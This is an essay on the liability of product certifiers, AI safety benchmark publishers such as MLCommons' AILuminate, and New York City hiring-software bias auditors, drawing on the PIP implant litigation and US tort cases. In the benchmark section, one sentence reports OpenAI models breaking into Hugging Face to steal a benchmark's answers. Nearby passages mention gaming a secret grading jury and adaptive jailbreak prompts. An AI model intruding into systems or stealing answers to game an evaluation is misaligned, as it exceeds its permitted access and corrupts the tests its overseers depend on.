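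PIP's insurer, Allianz, said the authorities had forced it to cover the company. French courts ordered Allianz to compensate some patients, in one case with €19,650, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. The policy covered only harm in France and its overseas territories. In June 2020 the EU Court of Justice ruled that this limit was not indirect discrimination by nationality, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*. A woman who had received her implants in Germany therefore could not claim against Allianz, and PIP itself was bankrupt. TÜV Rheinland, by contrast, was solvent, and EU law required notified bodies to carry liability insurance.

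### What the EU court decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer was not using the approved silicone. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive on medical devices required of a notified body.

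The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records (*Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, 2017). The directive permitted all three but left them to the body's judgment. Once there was evidence that a device might not comply, however, the body had to take "all the steps necessary" to meet its obligations.

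The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but that a patient's right to compensation for careless work depends on national law. The directive contained no rule on such compensation, and the court would not infer one from the insurance requirement. National courts still had to treat these claims no less favourably than comparable domestic ones, and could not make them practically impossible to win.

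TÜV Rheinland had a duty to act only once there were warning signs. This duty was difficult to apply because the best evidence of the fraud was in PIP's purchase records, which the certifier was not otherwise required to read. German and French judges applied the same EU ruling and reached opposite conclusions about whether TÜV Rheinland should have acted.

### Opposite results in Germany and France

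Schmitt lost in June 2017. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Auslegung der Medizinprodukterichtlinie* (2017), the judges accepted the lower court's finding that nothing before December 2008 should have made TÜV Rheinland suspicious. An American regulator's warning concerned saline implants, and TÜV Rheinland had learned of it only in 2011. Schmitt argued that silicone implants were so dangerous, and the gel so easy to swap, that these risks alone were warning enough. The judges replied that a product's general dangers are not evidence that a particular manufacturer is breaking the rules. They refused to consider some further evidence because Schmitt had presented it too late.

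The criminal investigation gave the French judges more evidence of what the auditors had seen. The auditors had told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit, and they had inspected PIP's purchasing department. PIP deleted its purchases of industrial gel from the database but left the Nusil figures unchanged. According to those figures, purchases fell sharply from 2002, and PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants. If each implant held 300 grams, that year's production needed six tonnes of gel.

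The Cour de cassation upheld the finding that this anomaly was obvious and justified an unannounced visit. Employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming, so a surprise visit would have exposed it. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would also have confirmed that PIP was filling implants with something else.

TÜV Rheinland had serious objections. PIP bought seven other Nusil gels, so an auditor would have had to pick out the right orders, allow for existing stock and cancellations, and compare the result with the number of implants. Auditors normally check samples of records rather than reconstruct a factory's supplies. Reported ruptures gave no warning, since TÜV Rheinland put PIP's rate for 2002–2007 at around 0.04%, in line with other manufacturers. These objections would be more persuasive if the orders had been missing for a month or two, but a full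 year without any, after a steep fall, is hard to explain by stock or an unlucky sample.

The French cases took many years to reach that conclusion.

| Date | Court | Result for TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to about 1,700 women |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not at fault |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, second case | Liable, with €60 million in advance payments for 20,000 women |
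| June 2017 | Bundesgerichtshof | Not liable to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 decision overturned |
| February 2020 | Bundesgerichtshof | Liability to patients possible in principle |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, second case | Liable |
| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, first case again | Liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Fault confirmed, with much of the damages question sent to Lyon |

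Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018) reports that TÜV Rheinland had already paid €5.8 million when an appeal court ruled in its favour in 2015, and that 1,700 women then faced having to return the money. The government later told the Assemblée nationale that the Cour de cassation overturned the 2015 decision because the appeal court had not examined whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the mismatch. TÜV Rheinland still maintained that the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018).

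After 2021, much of the argument was about when TÜV Rheinland's responsibility began. A woman who received her implants before the company should have noticed anything can't say that a better audit would have spared her. The Aix court held the company responsible for sales from April 2001, before the fraud had begun. The Paris court chose September 2006, although it had found that the missing purchases were visible in 2004. The Cour de cassation rejected both dates as inconsistent with the courts' own findings. The Paris court's date had excluded the claims of several hundred women, many from Colombia, Venezuela and England, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported.

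The second of the 2023 rulings also upheld the liability of TÜV Rheinland France, a sister company that had carried out most of the audits as a subcontractor (Cour de cassation, 2023). The company argued that only the notified body decided on certificates. But its auditors had played down the problems they found and recommended keeping the certification. TÜV Rheinland France had also grown too close to PIP, and had even set the notified body's fee. A subcontractor that only gathers evidence for an auditor therefore cannot assume that the auditor alone will be liable.

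Women whose implants had not ruptured could also receive damages. The court allowed damages for anxiety because official advice to have regular checks or remove the implants had left each woman uncertain about her health. Many received provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000. Full compensation can be higher, and in February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

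The German position also changed. A health insurer claimed about €50,000 from TÜV Rheinland for operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof (2020) ruled that the certification contract did not protect patients, because PIP signed it to get its products onto the market. But the court held that medical device legislation did protect them, and that a notified body could be liable if it carelessly broke those rules. It sent the case back to the Nuremberg court. Under both German and French law, a certifier can now owe patients compensation, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed.

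Neither the French nor the German litigation has clearly ended, and no final judgment from Lyon or Nuremberg appears to be public. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further French rulings from 2024 on the certifier's duty to inspect.

### What the Medical Device Regulation changed

The EU adopted a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017, and Wery (2017), in *Voici le nouveau cadre juridique pour les dispositifs médicaux*, presented it as a consequence of the implant scandal. It began to apply in 2021, with long transition periods for older devices. Several of its rules address what went wrong at PIP:

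- The notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once a year, and at least once every five years it must arrive unannounced and test a sample of devices.
- For the highest-risk devices it must test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantity bought with the number of finished products.
- A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
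- A manufacturer that applies to a new notified body must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications.
- Manufacturers must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk of the device and the size of the firm.

PIP used industrial gel for more than seven years, so at least one surprise visit would have taken place in that time, though possibly after most of the implants were sold. Comparing quantities would probably have exposed the fraud sooner.

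The regulation still leaves a notified body's liability to national law, but it should make carelessness easier to prove. Schmitt had to show that there had been a warning sign before she could fault the lack of unannounced visits. Because those visits are now compulsory, a patient today could point to one that never took place, but she would still have to prove that it would have prevented her injury.

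### American seals on shoes and fire extinguishers

American courts considered similar claims in the 1960s over marks that no law required. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman had bought shoes that carried the Good Housekeeping seal, slipped on her kitchen floor and been injured. She said the soles were dangerously slippery on vinyl. Hearst, which published *Good Housekeeping*, let advertisers use the seal and told readers that it satisfied itself that advertised products were good. The woman alleged that Hearst had not tested the shoes or had tested them carelessly.

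A California appeals court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation. Hearst argued, much as the rating agencies did later, that it had only expressed an opinion. The court held that Hearst had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal because it had presented itself as an independent party with special knowledge and had lent its reputation to the product for its own profit.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), an extinguisher exploded and injured someone. Underwriters Laboratories, a testing organisation whose label appears on many electrical and safety products, had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware allowed a negligence claim against the organisation under section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the rule on services that protect third parties.

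Under Section 324A, a person who never looked at the label can still have a claim, because somebody else's reliance on the tester is enough. For example, a manufacturer relies on a laboratory if it skips its own safety test because the laboratory has approved the design. In *Hanberry*, by contrast, the claim depended on the buyer's own trust in the seal.

A claimant who did not rely on the tester's work may try to show that the tester's carelessness increased the danger, but this is hard to do. In *Myers v. United States* (1994), a case about federal mine inspectors, an appeals court compared the danger with what it would have been if nobody had inspected. By that test, a careless inspector who misses a hazard has usually not increased it. A compulsory certificate may be different, because the manufacturer could not have sold the product without one. The French judges reasoned similarly about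 PIP, finding that proper checks would have stopped the sales, without asking whether each woman had noticed the CE mark.

A mark also covers only what its owner claims to have assessed. In *Yanase v. Automobile Club of Southern California* (1989), an attacker killed a guest in the car park of a motel that the club had listed and rated in its guidebook. His widow's claim failed because the club had said nothing about the safety of the area. An AI company could use the same argument if its certificate covered data security and the system gave dangerous medical advice.

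### TRUSTe and the reviews that never happened

A regulator can act against a mark's owner without waiting for an injured customer. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show they followed good privacy practices, and it told the public that it reviewed each certified company every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misrepresenting its certification process.

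The FTC did not have to prove that any certified website had misused personal data, because TRUSTe's false statement was about its own work. That makes such cases much simpler than *Hanberry* or the PIP litigation. But the payment came to less than $200 for each missing review, and none of it compensated a particular user for a loss. A certifier could also avoid this kind of case by promising less. If TRUSTe had never mentioned annual reviews, the FTC's complaint would have been weaker, and visitors would have learned even less from the seal.

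In *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications* (2011), Benjamin Edelman found that sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dishonest businesses have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get.

### Would certifiers become insurers of every product?

The argument for making a mark's owner liable is that the owner invites the public's trust and earns money from it, while buyers have no practical way to check products themselves. Certifiers reply that liability would make them insurers of every product they approve. The German appeal court that heard Schmitt's claim similarly thought that including patients in the certification contract would extend TÜV Rheinland's liability without limit.

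None of these courts treated a certifier like an insurer, which pays whether or not it was careless. *Hanberry* rejected liability without fault because Hearst had at most implied that it had tested samples and found the design satisfactory, so it should not have to pay when one pair of shoes had a manufacturing defect. The French courts likewise made TÜV Rheinland's liability depend on a warning sign its auditors should have recognised.

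The reply is more convincing about the amount at stake. If all 300,000 women received the average award from February 2023, the total would be nearly €5 billion. Many would never claim, and the 13 women in that case may have suffered more than most, but even a small fraction of that sum would be large for an organisation paid to audit a quality system. TÜV Rheinland is also unlikely to recover any of it from PIP. A careless certifier therefore bears the risk that the manufacturer cannot pay, even if the manufacturer committed fraud and the certifier only failed to notice.

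Capping the certifier's liability would shift that loss back to the patients. Requiring manufacturers to have adequate cover is fairer to both patients and certifiers, and the 2017 regulation is a step toward this. However, losses from fraud on PIP's scale could easily exceed what a small company can insure.

Hearst designed its own seal and could have told readers exactly what it had tested. TÜV Rheinland had less control over what patients believed, because EU law defines the CE mark and PIP applied it. The stronger reason for holding TÜV Rheinland liable is that PIP could not lawfully have sold the implants without its approval. The issuer of a voluntary certificate for an AI product has no such power over sales, so an injured user would probably have to argue, as Hanberry did, that she relied on what the issuer appeared to promise.

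## Benchmark publishers and the liability of those who write standards

Unlike a certifier such as TÜV Rheinland, which has agreed to assess a client's product, a benchmark publisher may have no client. It writes test questions and a scoring method, and other people decide which models to test and what to do with the scores. No court appears to have decided whether a benchmark publisher owes anything to someone hurt by a model that scored well. The closest precedents concern trade associations that wrote safety standards for blood banks and swimming pools, and courts have disagreed about whether those associations were liable.

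### How AILuminate turns replies into a grade

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a non-profit industry association whose board includes companies and academics, released version 1.0 in December 2024. The benchmark has over 24,000 prompts per language, which contractors wrote to provoke harmful replies in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and specialised advice. Each test consists of one prompt and one reply.

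In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that a jury of several language models labels each reply as violating the benchmark's rules or not, while people check a small share of the labels. MLCommons keeps the jury's membership and voting method secret, because a developer who knew them could filter out exactly the replies the jury would catch and get a perfect score for a model that isn't perfectly safe.

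The grade depends on the percentage of violating replies. For every grade except the top one, MLCommons divides this percentage by that of a reference system. It takes the two best-scoring openly available small models and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. The last column of the table assumes a reference score of 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating replies in this example |
|---|---|---|
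| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of replies | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference score | Up to 1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference score | 1–3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference score | 3–6% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 6% or more |

A "Very Good" system in this example could give 100 violating replies to 10,000 prompts. Its grade could also fall if the small models improved, even if the system itself stayed the same. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 results for 15 systems, of which four were Very Good, eight were Good and none was Excellent.

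### What a good grade does not show

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate does not test for bias, long conversations, expert attackers or inaccurate medical advice. In the specialised advice category, the jury mainly checks for a missing disclaimer. An assistant that suggested ibuprofen to the kidney patient in the earlier example would therefore probably pass if it also told her to consult a doctor. The omission of expert attackers also matters because, in a related study, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under attack and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

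The grades are also uncertain. MLCommons tuned the jury to avoid passing unsafe replies, so it marks many safe ones as unsafe. The reference score has the same bias, which reduces the effect on grades, but the plausible range for one system can still span more than one grade.

A grade applies only to the configuration that MLCommons tested. Two models from the French company Mistral received a grade of Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output. If a hospital adds its own instructions to a graded model, MLCommons would consider the resulting system untested.

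### How the limits drop out on the way to the buyer

MLCommons prints the benchmark's main limits on its results page and warns that a good grade does not mean a system is "risk free". A developer advertising its grade need not mention any of these limits. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow it to advertise the overall grade alone if it states the system, the language, the benchmark version and the date it retrieved the result, and adds a footnote about MLCommons' trademarks. The guidelines do require statements to be "clear and correct" and forbid any suggestion that MLCommons endorses the product.

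A hospital's purchasing manager might see only the words "Very Good" and a trademark notice. MLCommons designed the grade for people like her. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a single grade should help non-technical users answer questions such as "Should I buy this system?" insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) described the results as analysis that companies could use immediately in their decisions. MLCommons' president, Peter Mattson, told AIwire in 2024 that he wanted grades "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

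A buyer who looked up "Good" could still be misled. The results page describes the rating as a "competitive" level of safety, which is a comparison with other chatbots, but MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls it the "minimum acceptable level of safety", which sounds like approval.

The messaging guidelines end with a long disclaimer in which MLCommons provides the benchmark "as is", accepts no responsibility for services that anyone chooses because of it, and excludes liability even for gross negligence. This is hard to reconcile with a grade meant to help people choose, and S&P's disclaimers failed in Australia over a similar contradiction. MLCommons already requires a footnote about its trademarks, and could reduce the problem by adding a sentence about what the grade leaves out.

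### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many benchmarks come with less explanation than AILuminate. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models, mainly for construct validity, or whether a test measures what its authors say it measures. The team, which included researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and Stanford, filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conference series by keyword and then with a language model. Twenty-nine experts made the final selection and answered a fixed set of questions about each benchmark.

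Nearly every paper had a weakness. About 78% defined what they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often relied on disputed terms such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the papers used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% offered evidence that the test was valid. At least 27% took some of their questions from whatever data was easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maths exam sat without calculators, where the examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would not predict how a model handles awkward numbers.

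Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without them, a buyer may mistake chance for a difference in quality. On a 500-question test, a model that is right 90% of the time will typically score about 1.3 percentage points above or below that by chance, so a two-point lead over a rival is weak evidence that it is better.

Most papers in the review had one main reviewer, and where two people assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so its percentages describe academic practice better than industry practice.

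Scores can also become misleading after publication. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems from 2021. When outside researchers gave models a new set of similar problems, scores dropped significantly, and Bean and colleagues think the original questions had probably leaked into training data. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face tried to steal a benchmark's answers, and Hugging Face had to stop the intrusion itself. Neither benchmark's publisher is known to have compensated anyone.

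MLCommons has tried to anticipate such problems. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the makers of AILuminate's predecessor listed risks that could give people a false sense of safety, and that the list grew during work on AILuminate. An appendix to the paper by Ghosh and colleagues records which remedies MLCommons had adopted. MLCommons had adopted none of the three remedies for the risk that the prompts do not reflect the variety of real use. Publishing this is good scientific practice, but the blood bank and swimming pool cases suggest that it could also help a claimant.

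### Two courts on the same blood bank association

In August 1984 William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey and received platelets infected with HIV. The local blood bank that supplied them followed the standards of the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), which had never handled the blood or dealt with Snyder. No direct test for HIV was available until 1985. A hepatitis test could have identified many high-risk donors, but the AABB had declined to recommend it.

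A jury found the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB) negligent and responsible for 30% of the $1.35 million in damages, or $405,000. New Jersey's highest court upheld the verdict. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks*, Pollock (1996) stressed the association's power over its members. The AABB inspected and accredited them every year, and state officials accepted its inspection reports in place of their own. The local blood bank's director called the standards "basically the Bible of the blood center" and testified that he would have used the hepatitis test if the AABB had recommended it.

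The AABB argued that the science had been inconclusive. Justice Pollock replied that a duty arises when harm is foreseeable, even if nobody has proved the danger. Dr Bove, who spoke publicly for the association, wrote privately in December 1982 that his "current best guess" was an infectious agent that blood could spread. The court also found that the AABB had invited hospitals and patients to rely on its procedures.

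A patient known as N.N.V. was infected during surgery in California in December 1984 and sued the same association. He lost in the California Court of Appeal in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999). The judges asked whether anyone could have foreseen in 1984 that the proposed measures would make the blood supply safer, a narrower question than the New Jersey court had asked. Studies of the hepatitis test conflicted. Using the test would have excluded healthy donors and might have attracted infected people who wanted to find out whether they had AIDS. No federal agency had recommended it. N.N.V. also had no evidence that any of the measures would have excluded the donor who infected him.

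The California judges accused the New Jersey court of using hindsight, and thought an association should not have to pay for taking the side of a scientific debate that turned out to be wrong. Their criticism is strong, since the AABB's view was the majority view at the time. But the New Jersey court had better evidence than the California court that a different recommendation would have changed what the blood bank did.

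The California decision does not protect every standard-setter. The court distinguished an earlier case, *FNS Mortgage* (1994), about a plumbing association that had kept a manufacturer's pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. That association could be liable to consumers because it had assessed particular products, whereas N.N.V. complained only about general recommendations. Judge Amos, who dissented in part, noted that the majority had answered only a narrow question, leaving open whether the AABB owed patients any other duty.

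### The diving board and the 1974 study

In 1991 Shawn Meneely, aged 16, dived from a jump board into a private pool, hit his head on the sloping bottom and was paralysed. The board was labelled as suitable for a type of pool defined by the National Spa and Pool Institute (NSPI), a trade association. NSPI's standards were voluntary, and Heidt (2010) notes that the institute made no effort to check whether anyone followed them or to punish those who did not.

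In 1974 a research firm hired by NSPI reported that water alone could not be relied on to slow a diver to a safe speed before he hit the bottom. NSPI kept its standard and published a brochure that taught divers to steer upwards. A jury held NSPI responsible for 60% of Meneely's $11 million in damages, or $6.6 million.

The Washington Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (Schultheis, 2000), reasoning that someone who volunteers to protect others must do it carefully. NSPI had volunteered by writing standards that it knew manufacturers would follow. NSPI had no formal power over them, but a manufacturer that refused to approve its diving board for these pools would have lost sales to competitors.

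The parties disputed the link between the standard and the injury. A contractor built the pool in 1965 without using NSPI's specifications, and the pool's dimensions differed slightly from the standard. The man who sold the replacement board never measured the pool. Meneely's experts persuaded the jury that the pool was close enough to the standard at the point where he hit his head.

### Control, knowledge and reliance

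| Case | Control over members | Knowledge of the danger | Reliance on the association | Duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Snyder* | Inspected and accredited them | Internal memos acknowledged the risk | The blood bank would have followed its advice | Yes |
| *Meneely* | None, apart from market pressure | Its own study reported the risk | Manufacturers followed the standard and cited it on a label | Yes |
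| *N.N.V.* | Accredited them, but this was not at issue | Experts disagreed about the remedies | No evidence that other advice would have helped | No |
| *Beasock* (New York, 1985) | None | Did not decide the case | The industry had adopted the standard | No |

Courts disagree most about whether an association must be able to control manufacturers before it can be held liable. *Trade Association Tort Liability* reports that New York courts refused to hold associations liable in *Beasock*, a case about tyres, and in a case against NSPI, because neither association could make manufacturers comply. Alabama's highest court held that an association could owe a duty without such control. In New Jersey, *Snyder* has not greatly expanded associations' liability. The blog Drug & Device Law (2021) describes a later decision, under the law of New Jersey and Washington, D.C., that required an association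 to be able to control its members and enforce its standards before it could be held liable. Wolfson's *Bailey v. Edward Hines Lumber Co.* explains that an Illinois court held in 1999 that a trade association owed no duty to construction workers who relied on its installation instructions.

Control also mattered in *Hall v. E.I. du Pont* (1972), but that case went against the defendants. Blasting caps had exploded and injured 13 children, who could not tell which company had made the caps. According to LexPlug, the court held that the manufacturers and their trade association could be jointly liable if they had acted together to control the product's risks.

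### An academic benchmark and an industry one

A university group that posts a set of questions has no control over developers and may not know who uses its work. In New York, a claim against the group would probably fail for that reason. Under *Meneely*, the group might owe a duty if it learned of a dangerous error and left it in place. Suppose a medical benchmark's answer key marks a harmful drug dose as correct. A doctor reports the mistake, and the group does nothing while developers keep advertising their scores. An injured patient could plausibly argue that the group owed her a duty, but she would still have to show that the hospital relied on the score or that the error affected the model's advice.

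MLCommons has more control because it runs the official test, forbids developers to publish unofficial results, and can permanently ban a developer that breaks its rules. But it cannot stop anyone from selling or using a model. Because it grades named products, it resembles the plumbing association in *FNS Mortgage* more than the AABB in *N.N.V.* Its non-profit status might not protect it much. The AABB was tax-exempt too, but the New Jersey court emphasised its members' financial interests, and companies that sponsored AILuminate could choose to have their own systems included in the first results. A court would have even less reason to sympathise with a company that sold a benchmark for profit.

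The kidney patient would probably still lose against MLCommons, because AILuminate tested neither the accuracy of medical advice nor the hospital's app. Someone whom a chatbot encouraged to harm himself, in a single reply of the kind AILuminate tests, would have a stronger claim. He would need to show that MLCommons knew its jury was passing such replies and left a high grade in place, and that a deployer chose the chatbot because of the grade. The disclaimer would not bind him as a contract, since he never agreed to it, but a court might treat it as evidence of how little MLCommons had undertaken to do.

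### Free speech and the risk to open research

Publishing questions and scores is a form of speech, and a publisher could argue, as rating agencies have, that its verdict is an opinion. The AABB argued similarly that liability would punish it for taking part in public debate. The New Jersey court answered that the jury had faulted the AABB for failing to recommend a test to its members, not for its lobbying. That answer is weaker against a university group that only publishes. MLCommons would find it harder to argue that it is only speaking, because it also runs tests and polices the use of its grades.

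The California judges worried more about research. They feared that experts would avoid standards bodies until a consensus had formed, and that associations would hesitate to revise a standard because the change might look like an admission of fault. AI safety benchmarks seem particularly vulnerable to this because they often deal with hazards on which there is little consensus, and because volunteers led much of the work on AILuminate. If those volunteers or their employers faced claims for physical injury, many would probably stop contributing.

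The judges in *Meneely* answered the same objection by saying that their decision was narrow, because NSPI had ignored a warning from its own study. That reassures associations that act on what they learn, but it also gives them a reason not to commission such studies. MLCommons' published list of unadopted remedies would be obvious evidence in a lawsuit. If courts treated every admitted limitation as knowledge of a danger, publishers would be safer admitting nothing, and buyers would know even less about what a grade means.

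A duty only to correct or warn about specific, known errors would avoid most of this harm. It would not penalise a publisher for an honest choice between competing methods, and it would be fairly easy to meet. NSPI would have had to change a standard that a whole industry had used to build its pools, but a benchmark publisher can usually correct an answer key or withdraw a grade quickly. The correction would still have to reach people who had seen the old grade in an advertisement. MLCommons already requires anyone who publishes results from a retired version of AILuminate to label them obsolete, and it could apply the same rule to a grade it no longer trusts.

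## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, bars employers from using AI software to score or screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. By contrast, nobody has to consult a benchmark such as AILuminate before using a chatbot. Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit and places no duty on the company that built the software. Few employers have published an audit. Meanwhile, a federal judge in California has let a job applicant sue a software company directly.

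### Who has to do what

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify applicants, if it "substantially" assists or replaces the employer's own judgment. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other criterion would need an audit.

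The same department enforces the law. Its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), states that the company that created the software "is not responsible for a bias audit". The company may hire an auditor and share the result with its customers, but each employer must still make sure an audit took place.

An auditor must be impartial. It cannot have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and it cannot work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. Unlike a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland, an auditor needs no official designation, and the department keeps no list of approved auditors.

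The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website, including the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the software, at least ten business days before doing so. According to the text of the law on intro.nyc, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An auditor who does the work badly does not violate this law.

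### What the impact ratio measures

The main result of a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software advances to the next stage, then divides it by the share for the group with the highest share. The auditor calculates the ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply to a hotel chain, and its software advances 400 of the men and 240 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and calls for investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the hotel chain could publish its 0.75 and keep using the software without breaking that law, though it might be breaking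 other laws against discrimination.

A high ratio can also hide serious faults. The table compares the hotel's software with two other invented programs.

| What the software does | Men advanced, out of 1,000 | Women advanced, out of 800 | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours men | 400 | 240 | 0.75 |
| Ignores the applications and picks at random | 400 | 320 | 1.00 |
| Rejects all 90 disabled applicants (50 men and 40 women) | 400 | 320 | 1.00 |

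The random program is useless, but it gets a perfect ratio because it treats men and women alike. The program that rejects disabled applicants also gets a perfect ratio because the required categories cover only sex, race and ethnicity, not disability or age. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, mentions a 2023 settlement with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission over software that automatically screened out older applicants. An audit that met New York's requirements could have missed this screening.

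For software that gives each applicant a score, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median, the middle score among all applicants. If half the men and half the women score above it, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00, but an employer that interviews only the top 5% could still interview only men.

A few applicants' scores can also greatly change the ratio for a small group. In one of the department's worked examples, the ratio is 0.82 for women but 0.33 for Asian women. Only 12 Asian women applied, and three scored above the median. If two more had, their ratio would have been about 0.56. The department has set no standard for statistical significance, so a reader must judge whether such a figure reflects bias or chance.

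An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the summary includes the reason and the group's selection rate. In another of the department's examples, Native American women are the only group with a ratio below 0.8, at 0.789. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio.

### Pooled data and figures from the vendor

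An audit can combine records from several employers that use the same software. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the software. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide the results at a particular company.

Suppose a program advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. At each company, the less successful group advances at 0.6 times the rate of the other. Together, the two companies advanced 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.00, and both companies can publish that figure.

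*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that auditors should calculate ratios for each position, because employment standards already consider the effect on applicants for a single position. It notes that the department's worked example seems to pool data across positions and even employers. The department's guidance confirms that employers whose data is pooled need not have hired for the same type of job.

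In the department's example, the vendor collects the records and gives them to the auditor. The published summary must state where the data came from, but the rule does not require the auditor to check the figures against the original applications or to examine the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says the city largely let auditors decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also list data reliability among the issues that need attention in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas.ai, a company that sells help with these audits, so they know the practical problems but also have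 a commercial interest in stricter rules.

An auditor could therefore calculate every ratio correctly from figures the vendor had compiled wrongly. An auditor without access to the records would have a better excuse than Standard & Poor's had for using its client's wrong figure in *Bathurst*, although the auditor could also have refused to sign.

Suppose the hotel chain switches to the program that rejects every disabled applicant. The hotel obtained the legally required audit and relied on a specialist's product. The vendor had no duty to arrange an audit, and its customers chose how to use the software. The auditor calculated all the required ratios, none of which concerned disability. The city could fine the hotel for a missing audit or notice, but both are in place, so nobody has violated Local Law 144.

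A rejected applicant would also have difficulty suing the auditor for negligence. The *Restatement* widens liability for someone with a public duty to supply information, but here the employer has the duty to publish. The hotel has a contract claim only if it hired the auditor itself, and the contract may cap what it can recover.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For the study *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and examined the websites of 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

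These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Others may have sent notices by email or hidden an audit somewhere hard to find. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair by this measure, but employers with worse results had good reason to keep them private. Publishing a low ratio could prompt a discrimination claim, and no federal rule protects an employer that does so. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that suspects its software is biased may therefore find it cheaper to risk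 the fine than to publish an audit.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and that people disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also concluded that lobbying had narrowed the law's definition until most companies considered their software exempt. The interviews can't establish how common these problems are, but the problems plausibly explain the students' results.

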